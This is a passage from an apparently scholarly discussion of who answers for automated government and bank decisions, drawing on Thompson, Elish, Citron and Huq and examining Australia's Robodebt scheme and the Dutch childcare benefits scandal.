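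A committee still has advantages. The head of a profitable trading office can put pressure on one validator more easily than on nine people from different departments. Members also know different things, so a lending officer may spot a bad assumption that a statistician would accept. Replacing the committee with one person would make it simpler to assign blame, but would lose these benefits.

Britain keeps the committee but also makes a named manager responsible for the procedure by which the bank approves its models. After a failure, the regulator can question that manager at once, without first working out what each committee member contributed. A large bank may have hundreds or thousands of models, so it would be unreasonable to punish her for each mistake. If she ran the procedure well and a model failed anyway, perhaps no individual will be at fault.

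A bank could narrow the gap by recording how each member voted and why, and by naming one person to enforce each condition. JPMorgan's validators had a plan to fix the spreadsheets, but they needed someone with the authority to switch off the model the day the office missed the deadline.

### What banks owe each applicant

After a bank approves a model, it still has duties to the people it scores. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. For example, if a bank refused a cleaner a loan because her income was irregular, it might have to tell her so, and she could then correct a mistake or apply elsewhere.

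This duty also means that a committee should reject a lending model that predicts defaults well but can't produce accurate reasons, because the bank would break the law each time it used the model to refuse someone. The bank can meet the duty without a case reviewer reading the application, as long as the reasons are accurate.

### Why a bank can tolerate more errors

Bad loans are a normal cost of lending. Suppose a bank earns €500 on a €10,000 loan if the customer repays and loses €5,000 if she defaults. On average, it profits from lending to anyone whose chance of default is below 500/5,500, or about 9%. If it lends to 100,000 people and 5% of them default, it loses €25 million on those loans, earns €47.5 million on the others and makes a net profit of €22.5 million. The bank's directors can reasonably accept 5,000 bad loans because the bank bears the loss and has set aside capital for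 it.

A bank that wrongly refuses a good customer gives up €500 of its own profit, so it has some reason to look for such mistakes. This protects customers only weakly, because the €500 excludes the customer's own loss, and other lenders may refuse her as well if they all use the same credit score. A benefits agency, by contrast, saves money when it wrongly refuses someone, and the claimant bears the loss. She can't take her claim to a competing agency, and the statute entitles her to the benefit, whereas hardly anyone has a legal right to a loan.

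The American guidance defines model risk from the bank's point of view. In 2011 regulators defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences", and gave a bank's financial loss, poor decisions and damaged reputation as examples. In 2026 they narrowed the definition to adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, a model that wrongly refuses benefits to 50,000 seasonal workers would carry little model risk unless the benefits agency later had to pay them.

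## What each kind of approval makes someone answerable for

Suppose the housing agency uses both system approval and case sign-off, and still refuses the cleaner's claim. The case reviewer, who signed off on the refusal, answers for that one outcome and the facts behind it, including which payslips she opened and why she accepted €300 as the cleaner's weekly income. The deputy director, who approved the system, answers for the rule that divides by 52, the tests, the number of errors the agency expected, and the decision to automate housing claims at all.

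The reviewer and the deputy director can't answer each other's questions, because the reviewer doesn't know who checked the rule against the statute and the deputy director has never heard of the cleaner. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call this "fragmented responsibility", where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In a responsibility void, by contrast, nobody is responsible for the outcome. An agency can come close to a void if the reviewer assumes that somebody tested the rule and the deputy director assumes that reviewers will catch whatever the tests missed.

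The American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems both make general rules and decide individual cases, two tasks that *Bi-Metallic* and *Londoner* kept apart, without the safeguards of either. The programmer who writes the division by 52 in effect makes a rule without consulting the public, and the software then applies it to the cleaner without a hearing. The two approvals put a person back at each step, but that person may have very little control over it.

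### Four conditions for answerability

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole organisation. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he adds that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for those who made the mistakes. Blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or equally innocent.

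Thompson would judge each official personally. He would hold an official responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. For an approval, that depends on what the signer could know, change and refuse. What the signer recorded also matters, because without a record a forum may be unable to establish those facts.

| Condition | Case reviewer | Approving official |
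|---|---|---|
| Could know | The claimant's evidence, if the file contains it and there is time to read it | The rule, the test results and the expected errors, but not whom the errors will affect |
| Could change | One outcome | The rule, the threshold, the tests and the time reviewers get |
| Could refuse | To sign one decision | To let the system start |
| Leaves on record | The documents opened, the time spent and the reasons | The version approved, the legal analysis, the expected errors and any conditions |

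Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines common excuses that officials give. A reviewer might say that any of her colleagues would have signed the same refusal. That may be true, but each colleague could say it too, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had been ready to do the same.

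The deputy director might say that he did not know about the averaging. Ignorance excuses him only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if he did not foresee this particular one, because programmers who turn a statute into code often get a rule wrong. If he never asked a lawyer to compare the code with the statute, his excuse is poor.

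Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, but others should judge it against the options he had. Similarly, a reviewer with 58 seconds per claim can still choose to sign, fall behind or complain to a supervisor.

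Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. An inquiry that finds nobody who caused 50,000 wrong refusals may still find one person who left the income period out of the legal check.

Citron's proposals would supply much of the record. She wants every automated system to keep an audit trail of the facts and the rule behind each small step, including the names of the people who entered those facts. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

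### The moral crumple zone

A human operator who had little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, as it was designed to, and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. They raised its nose when they needed to lower it. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. One did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had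 begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

A system approval can do the same to case reviewers. Suppose the housing agency's approval file lists them as the safeguard against wrong refusals, but nobody tests how many they catch. Every wrong refusal that gets through will look like a reviewer's failure. The deputy director could prevent this by adding deliberate errors to a trial and recording in the file how many the reviewers catch. If they catch about half of the wrong proposals, for example, the agency would be accepting in advance, by approving the system, that about half will get through.

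Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and does not think every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, which may protect reviewers somewhat from blame. A reviewer who had the payslips, enough time and the authority to override is not a scapegoat, because they did have control over the outcome.

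### The case for individual sign-off

The argument for having a person sign each refusal runs as follows:

1. A refusal uses public power against a particular person because of facts about her.
2. The state owes such a person someone who considers her case, including reasons that nobody foresaw, and who can answer for the result.
3. Software cannot answer for anything, and the official who approved it never considered her.
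4. An official must therefore consider her case before the refusal takes effect.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against the claim that the state owes people a human decision. Where either a person or a machine-learning tool could do the task, he thinks the tool will often make fewer errors. He doubts that American law values taking part in proceedings for its own sake, since even the right to a lawyer in a criminal trial mostly protects the defendant's choice of someone to speak for them. He also does not accept that a human decision is more dignified, because a powerful stranger may rank someone in a hurry or dislike her, and she might avoid that with an impersonal machine.

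Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality. He would still not use machines for moral judgements or for questions where nothing measurable tracks what the agency wants to know.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that arguments from human error overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. This reply suits child protection better than an income limit of €250. The cleaner wants a person involved for a different reason: she wants to argue that the rule itself is wrong. Good calibration would not reveal the mistake if the agency measured it against old decisions that contained the same mistake. A court enforcing Huq's right could hear her argument, but few people take a housing benefit claim to court.

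Huq himself retells a story that supports her. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

The weakest step in the argument is the requirement that a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Taylor's story shows the value of human review, but that review came after the machine had flagged her. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to protect either accuracy or dignity, and argues that the law should support human agency by other means, alongside or instead of a human in the loop. The state can owe the cleaner real consideration of her case without owing everyone approval by a person in advance. Prior sign-off is then justified only if a later correction can't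 undo the harm and reviewers have time to read the file. If a reviewer signs after one second, nobody has considered her case, so the approval fails by the argument's own standard.

### The case for system approval

The rival argument starts from control:

1. People should answer for what they had the power to affect.
2. When software decides, earlier choices about rules, data, thresholds and tests settle most of the outcomes.
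3. An approving official can inspect those choices, demand changes and refuse to launch the system, while a case reviewer cannot.
4. The approving official should therefore answer for them.

Citron's evidence supports the claim about earlier choices. She describes benefits systems in California, Texas and Colorado that made many wrong decisions even though staff reviewed and finalised the results. According to a class action, California's system cancelled Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for more than 5,000 people who had missed an annual renewal that no law required. A 2007 audit found that Texas's system got four of six test cases for food stamps wrong. Colorado tried its system in a few counties for only 20 days before launching it statewide. Citron concludes that having staff finalise the computer's decisions makes little difference in practice.

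A critic can say that the approving official also has less control than he appears to. The deputy director signs a summary of work by dozens of people, most of which he could not check himself. Making him answer for all of it might only shift the blame to a more senior person who also had limited control. Finland's parliamentary committee had a similar worry when it rejected liability for the head of an agency.

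The reply is to hold him answerable only for his signature, since he did not write the rule or refuse the cleaner. He could have withheld it until a lawyer compared the rule with the statute, and a forum can fairly ask why he didn't. He also needs to be in a position to refuse. Thompson thinks that overseers must be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often rely on friends inside it. An official whose promotion depends on the launch date is a poor choice of approver. Green's proposal for approval by the public or an elected body would add some independence, but these approvers would probably know less about the code.

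### Appeals and compensation without fault

Even an official who approves a system carefully answers mostly to auditors, ministers and parliament. If the cleaner asks why she has no rent money, telling her that the software passed its tests doesn't help her.

In *Binary Governance* (2019), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski separates three kinds of concern that justify regulating algorithms. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, dignitary concerns are about respect for a person's dignity and autonomy, and justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the last two. She therefore proposes "binary" governance, which combines due process rights for individuals with regulation of the whole system. System approval is part of that regulation, while appeals are among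 the individual rights. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) also argues for letting people contest AI decisions in addition to regulating systems in advance.

The two halves can help each other. *Binary Governance* notes that the public may find individual stories of bias easier to accept than an agency's statistics, and that such stories can influence later policy. An appeal can also lead to an investigation that no single claim would justify. Suppose an expert charges €50,000 to examine the agency's software. That is far too much to spend on one housing benefit claim, but if the expert finds the averaging and the agency stops it, the cost is €1 for each of the 50,000 wrong refusals prevented in the first year. Citron argues that the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* handles this comparison badly, and that courts should count the future errors a correction prevents.

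An appeal often comes too late to prevent a loss. If the cleaner wins after six months, receiving the missing benefit does not cover her late fees, loan interest or moving costs. The agency can owe her that money even if every official acted carefully. Thompson points out that an organisation can pay compensation whether or not philosophers regard it as a moral agent. Compensating her also seems fair, because the public saves money by automating and she did not choose to bear the risk. Parliament could make such payments automatic, so she would not have to prove someone was careless.

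Compensation would also give the agency a financial reason to phone claimants before refusing them. On the assumptions used for *Mathews*, these calls cost about €940 per wrong refusal prevented, so an agency that pays no compensation saves money by not calling. If it had to pay €1,000 for each wrong refusal, on top of the benefit itself, calling would cost less than not calling. This works only if the agency compensates everyone it finds it has wrongly refused. If it paid only the few who appeal, the total would be too small to justify the calls.

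### A wrong refusal within the approved error rate

Suppose the software matches a claimant to the wage record of another woman with the same name and date of birth, and refuses the claim. The deputy director had accepted a 1% error rate in writing, based on honest tests, and the actual rate is below that.

The agency owes this claimant an explanation of her own case, so someone must look up the record and tell her about the mix-up. The deputy director owes parliament or the auditors a different explanation, covering why he thought 1% acceptable and what a lower rate would have cost. Neither explanation can replace the other. The agency also owes the claimant the benefit and compensation, because the approved rate was a forecast and did not reduce her entitlement.

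Nobody deserves punishment for this refusal. The deputy director made a defensible choice under uncertainty and recorded it. He would deserve punishment if he had hidden a worse test result, or if he had known about the mix-ups and ignored an easy way to prevent them. The harm to the claimant would be the same, but the deputy director could have known about it and stopped it.

### A false output approved in under a minute

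Suppose a language-model agent drafts a refusal that misstates a €130 payslip as €310. The draft is fluent and gives the right date and employer. A reviewer signs it after 50 seconds without opening the payslip.

Nevada planned something similar, though slower, for appeals over unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes a description of a tool that reads the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends a ruling, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the ruling signs it. A referee who disagrees revises the document, and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could expose faults in the tool, but if referees come to see them as investigations of themselves, they will have a reason to agree with its rulings.

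The reviewer at the housing agency must say honestly what she checked. Whoever set her quota must explain why 50 seconds seemed enough, and the deputy director must explain why he relied on her review as a safeguard. As before, the agency owes the claimant the remedy. It also owes the claimant a corrected explanation, because the first one was false.

Whether the reviewer deserves punishment depends on why she was so quick. Her log can help explain this, but only when compared with her colleagues' logs. If most of them also take about 50 seconds, she was working as the agency intended, and punishing her would make her a moral crumple zone. If they take 12 minutes and she had the same queue, she probably neglected her job. Her neglect is worse if she also clicked a statement that she had compared the income figure with the payslip. But if reviewers have no time to make that statement truthfully,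 it counts more against the manager who required it.

### An approving official who left before the harm appeared

Suppose the deputy director approves the division by 52 and retires two years later. Three years after that, a tribunal rules that the averaging is unlawful.

The current deputy director owes claimants and parliament the explanation, because the duty belongs to the office and someone has to perform it. She can explain what the agency is doing now but may not know why it approved the rule, so parliament or an inquiry should also question her predecessor. The agency owes the remedy, and claimants should not have to wait for it while the two officials dispute who was at fault.

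Retirement does not change whether the former official was at fault. An inquiry should judge him by what he knew, or should have found out, when he signed. He deserves blame if the file contained a lawyer's warning about seasonal workers, but probably not if a competent lawyer had approved the averaging. Even if he is to blame, his former employer may no longer be able to discipline him. It would be unfair to punish his successor for his approval. But once she learns of the ruling, she can stop the rule from being used, and she is responsible for each refusal she allows after that.

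Thompson expects inquiries to face this problem often, because many people shape an organisation over a long time and some have left by the time it fails. He still wants inquiries to name individuals. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, which left reformers unable to tell which jobs to redesign. His main remedy is to name people who must monitor the organisation's structure from then on and either change it or recommend changes. For an automated system, the agency could require each new deputy director to review the approval file and sign a renewal within three months. She would then have a reason to ask her predecessor about the division by 52 while he could still tell her what he knew.

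## Who was held answerable after Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to calculate debts that many benefit recipients did not owe, and it removed staff from most cases. Several officials behind the scheme had left the public service before anyone investigated their conduct. In August 2024 Parliament amended the law to make clear that former agency heads could still face an inquiry. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which a model selected files but staff handled them.

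### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, had for years compared the earnings benefit recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. The overview of the public inquiry's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), describes the old procedure. DHS picked the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay records.

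Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, online. If someone did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer reported. The period was often the whole financial year, although Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully declares no income while on the benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software divides it by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. That income would entitle her to only A$50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each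 of the 13 fortnights. The false debt is A$5,850, and a 10% penalty, which DHS called a "recovery fee", brings it to A$6,435.

If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. The woman could also end up with the false debt by confirming online that she had earned A$26,000, because the website did not warn her how the software would use her answer.

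### The removal of human checks

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. At least at the start, the department's website said people needed to keep payslips for only six months, yet the scheme went back about five years.

DHS had good evidence that many people would not respond. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some of the others had moved house or no longer checked the online account to which DHS sent the letter. In September 2016 the department nevertheless expanded from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, which was as many people as it had previously reviewed in a year. It had not properly evaluated the trials or tested the screens on users. By 27 January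 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

InQld (2023) reports that Robodebt cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, against a savings target of A$4.7 billion. DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

### Who approved the averaging

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy and law, identified the legal problem with averaging before the scheme existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs events from emails. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, a DSS policy official, wrote that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, which assessed earnings fortnightly. He could not see how the department could defend debts calculated this way in court, and warned that it could not let one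 "reach a tribunal".

On 18 December, a DSS lawyer then wrote, much more cautiously, that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody told DHS this before Christmas. Meanwhile, DHS asked its own lawyers whether it could apply the software's result automatically when someone failed to respond. They answered the questions they were asked and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

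In February 2015 DHS sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, advising that the proposal would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, authorising the two departments to develop the proposal further, including the necessary legislation.

A week later, Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, told two DSS officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He removed the reference to averaging from the draft for ministers and added that the scheme would not change how income was assessed. The final paper also stated that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March as part of the budget.

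The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a department secretary's signature on such a paper as a "warranty" to ministers that the paper identifies and explains all the issues. Ministers relied heavily on that warranty. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attached papers.

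### Tribunal rulings on single debts

Case reviewers did not check most debts, so the main independent check was an appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Appealing was hard because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some recipients still appealed, and tribunal members set aside a number of debts on the grounds that an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned.

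DHS applied each ruling only to the recipient it concerned. It looked for other evidence of that person's income, as the tribunal had directed, and continued to average everyone else's. According to the overview in barnoldlaw, DHS disagreed with the rulings and should have referred them to DSS for a possible appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. The rulings were unpublished, so other recipients could not easily find them.

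DHS used a similar approach in court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department could either defend averaging or recalculate her debt from other evidence. It chose to recalculate, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case before a judge ruled on the method. In effect, the department was relying on the problem Mason had warned about in tribunals to keep the scheme running. Anyone who pursued a challenge far enough could have her own debt corrected without threatening the use of averaging.

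### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

Newspapers published many stories about false debts in December 2016 and January 2017, including one about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister in December to explain the fault in averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. DSS then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had not supplied other information. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS produced the 2014 opinion and said DHS had since changed the proposal to let recipients correct the tax figures, although the proposal had always allowed this.

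The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that Robodebt's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An outside review can make a bad system harder to stop if the agency controls what the reviewer sees.

DHS also engaged the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme's practical problems, but never took delivery of its critical report. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that averaging tax data was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

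The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finally advised in September 2019 that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the dates the employer had reported. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data. Soon afterwards the Federal Court declared in another recipient's case that such data could not establish a debt.

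### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Information Age reports that about 526,000 people received a debt notice.

Recipients had also brought a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement, from June 2021, as interest for some of those affected. In approving it, Justice Bernard Murphy called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

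The recipients' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024. In 2025 the new attorney-general announced an agreement to pay another A$475 million (Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), an average of A$3,800 each.

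Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments from individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped the averaging. The government will also pay up to A$60 million to administer the scheme, and A$13.5 million in legal costs.

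### The Royal Commission on ministers

A new government came to power in May 2022 and set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. It reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations.

Holmes found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". In February he had signed a minute saying the law had to change, and in March he took a paper to Cabinet saying it did not, without asking why the two differed. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

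Other ministers faced narrower criticisms. The Goulburn Post reports that Holmes accused Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism of the scheme, and thought Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had. Stuart Robert had defended the accuracy of the debts with figures that, in her words, "he knew could not be right". Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, read that passage aloud (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

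These findings required ministers to explain themselves in public but carried no penalty. Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report.

### Breaches of the public service code

The Australian Public Service Commission examined 16 current and former officials and announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in total. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former secretaries of the Department of Human Services.

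The Commission found 12 breaches by Campbell. She had failed in 2017 to make sure her department sought legal advice on the scheme, had allowed a culture that stopped people from raising problems, and had caused averaging to resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. The Commission did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet.

Leon's 13 breaches included telling the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". She had raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with her chief lawyer the year before. The Commission also found that she was too slow to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion and too slow to stop the averaging once she had it.

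The other ten, whom the Commission did not name, had failed to pass on concerns, misled ministers or withheld material from an oversight body, among other things. The four who still worked in the public service faced reprimands, fines and demotions, although one retired before the sanction took effect. The Commission could not punish those who had already left, including Campbell and Leon. If they seek work with the public service again within five years, they must disclose the finding when asked.

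Officials who left their jobs avoided sanctions from their employer, but they could still have findings made against them. Holmes had recommended clarifying the powers to investigate former officials and allowing formal disciplinary declarations against them.

### The anti-corruption investigation

In April 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector examined the decision and found that the head of the Commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025.

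Her report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two people. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials about the averaging in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it thought the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission can compel witnesses to answer questions, but key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. A body that can force officials to explain themselves may therefore be poorly placed to get them punished. In its statement on the report, ACOSS (2026) called the findings devastating for victims and their families.

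The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. Holmes thought the contradiction between the February minute and the March paper should have prompted an obvious question. The deputy commissioner replied that departments often changed their minds while developing a proposal, and that a minister who was not a lawyer could rely on the secretaries' signatures. She also found that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after searching for better evidence. Robodebt omitted the search, but at least two of the officials who designed it honestly thought the principle was the same.

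In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) report cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC did find that he had not acted dishonestly or in bad faith, but it also accepted that a minister can be responsible to Cabinet for his department's failings without being personally at fault. Morrison could therefore still owe an explanation for Robodebt even though he was not corrupt.

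### Consequences by role in Robodebt

| Role | What followed |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Public criticism by the Royal Commission; Morrison cleared of corrupt conduct |
| Managers and senior officials | Code breaches by 12 people; sanctions for those still employed; findings of corrupt conduct against two |
| Case workers | No published finding against front-line staff |
| Agency and government | Refunds, cancelled debts and A$587 million in the two settlements, before the extra costs of the second |
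| Supplier | The department paid PwC the rest of its fee without receiving the final report |

Until at least 2019, Robodebt recipients took the blame for the software's errors, because they had to disprove debts with payslips they had no reason to keep. Case workers did not become a "moral crumple zone", partly because the scheme had removed most of them from the decisions. The Public Service Commissioner acknowledged that some front-line staff and junior officers had raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened.

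Compensation helped many more people than any finding of individual fault could have, but the public paid for it, at no cost to the officials responsible.

### Human staff and all-or-nothing recovery in the Netherlands

The Dutch case suggests that more case workers alone might not have fixed Robodebt. Staff handled the childcare benefit files that a risk-classification model selected, but under the recovery rule a family could still have to repay the whole benefit because of a problem with part of it.

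Suppose a family receives €12,000 for childcare and cannot document €600 of its costs. Proportional recovery would take back €600, but under an all-or-nothing rule the family owes the full €12,000. A case worker could review the file carefully, get every fact right and still send the larger bill. She could prevent the harm only if she had the power to depart from the rule and was willing to use it.

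The model affects which parents face such a rule. If two groups of parents make the same number of mistakes, but the model selects one group four times as often, that group will receive about four times as many of these bills. Testing the model could reveal this difference, but it would not show that €12,000 is an unreasonable penalty for a €600 problem, because the model does not calculate the penalty.

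Parliamentary inquiries reported on the Dutch scandal in 2020 and 2024, and it also led to data protection fines. The cabinet's resignation was a heavier political consequence than any the Robodebt inquiries imposed on ministers. But when a whole cabinet resigns, ministers who had nothing to do with childcare benefits leave along with those who did. Such a resignation can end the search for the people who wrote, approved or defended the rule, as Thompson warned about leaders who "take responsibility".

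### Whether a signed approval would have stopped either system

Morrison and the secretaries signed documents about Robodebt, but neither signature was an informed approval of the system. The minute Morrison signed mentioned averaging and the need to change the law, but it authorised only further work. The paper the secretaries signed went to the committee that could approve the scheme, but it did not mention averaging. The committee then approved a budget measure more than a year before the online system existed. The Royal Commission's overview describes no later step at which an official examined the finished software and accepted it for use.

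A real system approval in September 2016 would have had a fair chance of exposing the problem. The approving official could have asked for the results of the 2015 trials, in which most people did not respond, and for a comparison of 300 averaged debts with employers' pay records. Even a small sample would probably have contained many false debts, because irregular work is common among people who claim benefits for part of a year.

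The signature alone would have added little, since an official who trusted colleagues' assurances could have signed in good faith. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concludes that competent independent legal advice, obtained before the Cabinet committee met, would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. That seems right for 2015, but it is less certain that such advice would stop a department determined to continue, since DSS obtained a favourable opinion in 2017 and left an unfavourable one in draft in 2018.

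Holmes's recommendations deal with this better than requiring one opinion would. Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation must accompany it to Cabinet, and the proposal must state whether the government's central legal service has reviewed and agreed with that advice. Under this rule, ministers would have received the 2014 opinion along with any that was more favourable to the proposal. The prime minister's department reported in February 2026 that the government had implemented these changes. Holmes also wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms, so that outside experts could find an error like the averaging even if everyone inside had missed or hidden it.

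In the Dutch case, the official approving the risk model would also have had to examine what happened to families after the model selected them, and would have needed the power to refuse the launch because of the recovery rule. If the official believed that the law required full recovery, the most useful response would have been to ask parliament to change the law.

### Unlawful policy as the main cause

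Arguably, both scandals came from bad policy, and automation and missing signatures were side issues. In Robodebt, averaging was an unlawful way to prove a debt, whether a person or a computer did the calculation. DHS ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015 that also relied on annual tax figures when people did not respond. Michigan's investigators similarly confirmed false fraud findings by hand because their agency told them to average wages. In the Dutch case, the all-or-nothing rule could ruin a family even if the model had selected the family's file fairly and a careful person had handled it.

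This is a largely convincing explanation of why individual decisions were wrong, but a weaker one of why so many people were harmed. DHS planned 866,857 reviews for the first three years of tax data. At the old pace of 20,000 a year, its staff would have needed about 43 years, so the plan made financial sense only with very little human work. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did".

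The old compliance officers also asked employers for the missing dates before they raised a debt, which the software did not do. That step would have cleared the woman in the example above, and no official would have had to question the policy, because a payslip showing when she worked would have replaced the average.

Parliament might have made averaging lawful. Holmes points out that this would have meant retroactively changing the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition. Officials avoided that debate by leaving the word "averaging" out of the paper. A lawful version would still have billed people for money they had properly received while out of work, but members of parliament would have had to vote for it in public.
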